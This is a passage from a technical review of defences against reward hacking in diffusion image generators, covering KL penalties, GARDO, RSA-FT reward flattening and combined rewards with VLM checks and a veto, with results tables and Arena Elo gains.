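The human ratings in the section on pairwise models are better evidence. They show that generators trained with larger reward models matched prompts better, even though the training used the reward's gradient. But the ratings don't measure variety or artefacts, and a comparison of final generators can't show whether quality had begun to fall during training.

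Other studies suggest that neither size nor a generative readout alone prevents reward hacking. Training with ORM, which derives its score from token probabilities, still produced artefacts. Ban and colleagues trained a scalar model with 27 billion parameters on millions of votes, but it didn't prevent hacking either. A model that is both large and generative may do better, but testing this would require training a generator with it well past the point of best quality and measuring human preference and variety throughout.

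### Staying close to the original generator

The most common defence subtracts a penalty for leaving the original generator. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL( p_new ‖ p_original )

where p_new and p_original are the two generators' distributions of images. The best possible solution has a simple form:

p_new(x) ∝ p_original(x) · exp( r(x) / β )

If the reward model overrates one kind of image by a point, a generator trained with β = 1 makes that kind 2.7 times too often relative to the others. With β = 0.25, the factor is 55. A stronger penalty (a higher β) limits the effect of the error but doesn't correct it, and it holds back real improvements in the same way.

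Liang and colleagues observed this in training. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but once runs with and without it reached similar scores, their images showed similar hacking. Early stopping is still necessary with the penalty. They compared the images by eye, which doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the penalty.

*GARDO* uses several reward models to estimate uncertainty, and penalises drift mainly on images where the reward seems unreliable. It also updates the reference generator during training, so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling a better generator back to its starting point. With these two changes, training was as fast as without a penalty, and there was still less hacking. Rewarding variety as well raised the diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95 when GenEval was the training reward. However, the reward models can all make the same mistake. If none of them lowers its score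 for a duplicated limb, the uncertainty will be low and the penalty will be weak.

The survey of GRPO methods by Liu and colleagues describes other ways to constrain the generator. DDRL keeps it close to real training data instead of the original generator's outputs. DiverseGRPO groups the images for each prompt by similarity and gives a bonus to images in small groups, which raised the Vendi score by 13% to 18% without lowering quality.

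### Flattening the reward

If hacking exploits directions in which tiny changes raise the score, training could give less credit for scores that depend on such changes. This is the idea behind RSA-FT, from Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. It replaces the score of an image with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood around it:

r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ of length at most ρ

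Searching the whole neighbourhood would take too long, so RSA-FT takes one step of length ρ against the gradient. For small ρ, the result is approximately

r_flat(x) ≈ r(x) − ρ · ‖∇r(x)‖

RSA-FT lowers an image's score more when that score is more sensitive to small changes. It also makes a small harmful change to the generator's weights before calculating each update. The reward model doesn't need retraining, but every update requires another pass through the generator and the reward model.

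Kim and Sim first tracked sensitivity while they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. Sensitivity correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, which they didn't use for training. Sensitivity and hacking could both grow as training continues, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

They then added RSA-FT to several backpropagation methods. On one set of prompts, the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were:

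| Training | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore (withheld) | ImageReward (withheld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp + RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
| ReFL + RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.90 |

The withheld scores improved for both AlignProp and ReFL. The gain was much larger for AlignProp, but without RSA-FT it had barely raised its training reward, so RSA-FT may have helped mainly by making the training work. ReFL had already reached a high training reward without lowering the withheld scores, so there was little hacking for RSA-FT to remove. Seventeen people who compared images tended to prefer those from RSA-FT, though Kim and Sim acknowledge that this study was too small to be conclusive.

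RSA-FT uses the reward's gradient, so differentiability also makes a defence possible. RSA-FT can only reduce errors that depend on fine changes to the image. If a reward model consistently gives higher scores to saturated colours, small changes to the image may barely affect its score, and the score can still be wrong.

### Combining rewards

Another defence is to add a reward that penalises what the first one does not. When Liang and colleagues combined GenEval with HPSv2.1, the backgrounds returned and hacking began later, but the shortcuts came back with enough training.

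The choice of rewards matters more than their number. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with a published mixture of PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, GenEval and a text-reading reward. Gemini 3.5 Flash, as judge, preferred the trained model's images to the original's only 29% of the time. Their own system, published in October 2026, combines a preference score with VLM checks for specific failures.

The preference model is Qwen3.6-27B with a linear head, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss in one pass over about five million Arena votes. During training, the team slightly altered each image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and added faint noise, so that the score would depend less on these details. None of their ablations removes this step, so its effect is unknown.

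**Requested content.** This score comes from the yes/no checklists described in the section on human judgements.

A second checklist checks for unwanted content, such as prominent objects that the prompt didn't request. It applies only to the 3,140 of 10,000 prompts that leave little freedom. A request for a spaceship with "no background" qualifies, but "cat in red moccasins" doesn't, because it leaves the generator free to add a setting.

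**Known hacks.** The team examined 205 failures of a generator trained with the first three rewards and found two recurring problems, garbled text that nobody had requested and photorealism in place of a requested style such as a storybook illustration. A VLM can recognise garbled text in a single image. To check for unwanted photorealism, it compares the new image with one from the original generator, once in each order.

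The system puts the first three scores on a common scale by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, then adds them with equal weights. If the check for known hacks finds a problem, the system sets a positive preference score to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. For example, an image with garbled text and a preference score of 1.5 gets 0. Passing the check doesn't raise an image's score.

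Training used DiffusionNFT, which doesn't need the reward's gradient. The table shows how often Gemini preferred images from the trained FLUX.2-dev to the original's, with either the Arena model or PickScore as the preference reward:

| Rewards | Arena model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference + requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| The above + unwanted content | 64.2% | 58.1% |
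| The above + veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Training on five million preference votes alone brought almost no overall improvement. As this training continued, the Arena model's images stayed attractive but left out more and more of what the prompt asked for. Rewarding only the presence of requested content did even worse, at 36.6%. Using both rewards helps because each penalises the shortcut that the other allows.

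Training the preference model on more votes made it more useful within the combined reward. With the first three rewards, the win rate rose from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full dataset.

The ablations show how much the method of combination matters:

| Change | Arena model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Check every prompt for unwanted content, not only strict ones | 64.2% → 60.5% | 58.1% → 52.0% |
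| Apply the veto even where the "hack" suits the prompt | 63.5% → 55.9% | 57.1% → 57.0% |
| Reward the absence of hacks instead of using a veto | 63.5% → 52.6% | 57.1% → 41.9% |
| Average two checkpoints from one run, not two different runs | 66.0% → 64.4% | 62.6% → 56.1% |

The third row has the largest effect. A bonus for avoiding a hack gives the generator another score to exploit, whereas a veto only removes the reward for the hack. The veto didn't raise the overall win rate, but it shifted the generator's wins toward clean text and faithfulness. Averaging the weights with those of the earlier version then combined the strengths of both.

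Gemini also chose the best of five checkpoints for each run, which somewhat inflates its win rates. GPT-5.4 preferred the final Arena-model version to the original 57.2% of the time, compared with 66.0% for Gemini. Each result comes from a single random seed.

The human votes on the Arena leaderboard are stronger evidence. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1190 Elo points with the first three rewards, and to 1202 with the final version. The total gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60% of votes against the original. That gain is far larger than the margin of error of about 13 points on each rating, but the last 12 points are within it. The votes therefore support the combined reward but can't confirm that the veto and the averaging helped.

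A second generator, Ideogram 4, rose from 1204 to 1224 points after training with the first three rewards and an extra one for rendering text correctly. With the Arena preference model as the main reward and no checklists, the trained Ideogram 4 had won only 26.6% of comparisons with the original judged by Gemini.
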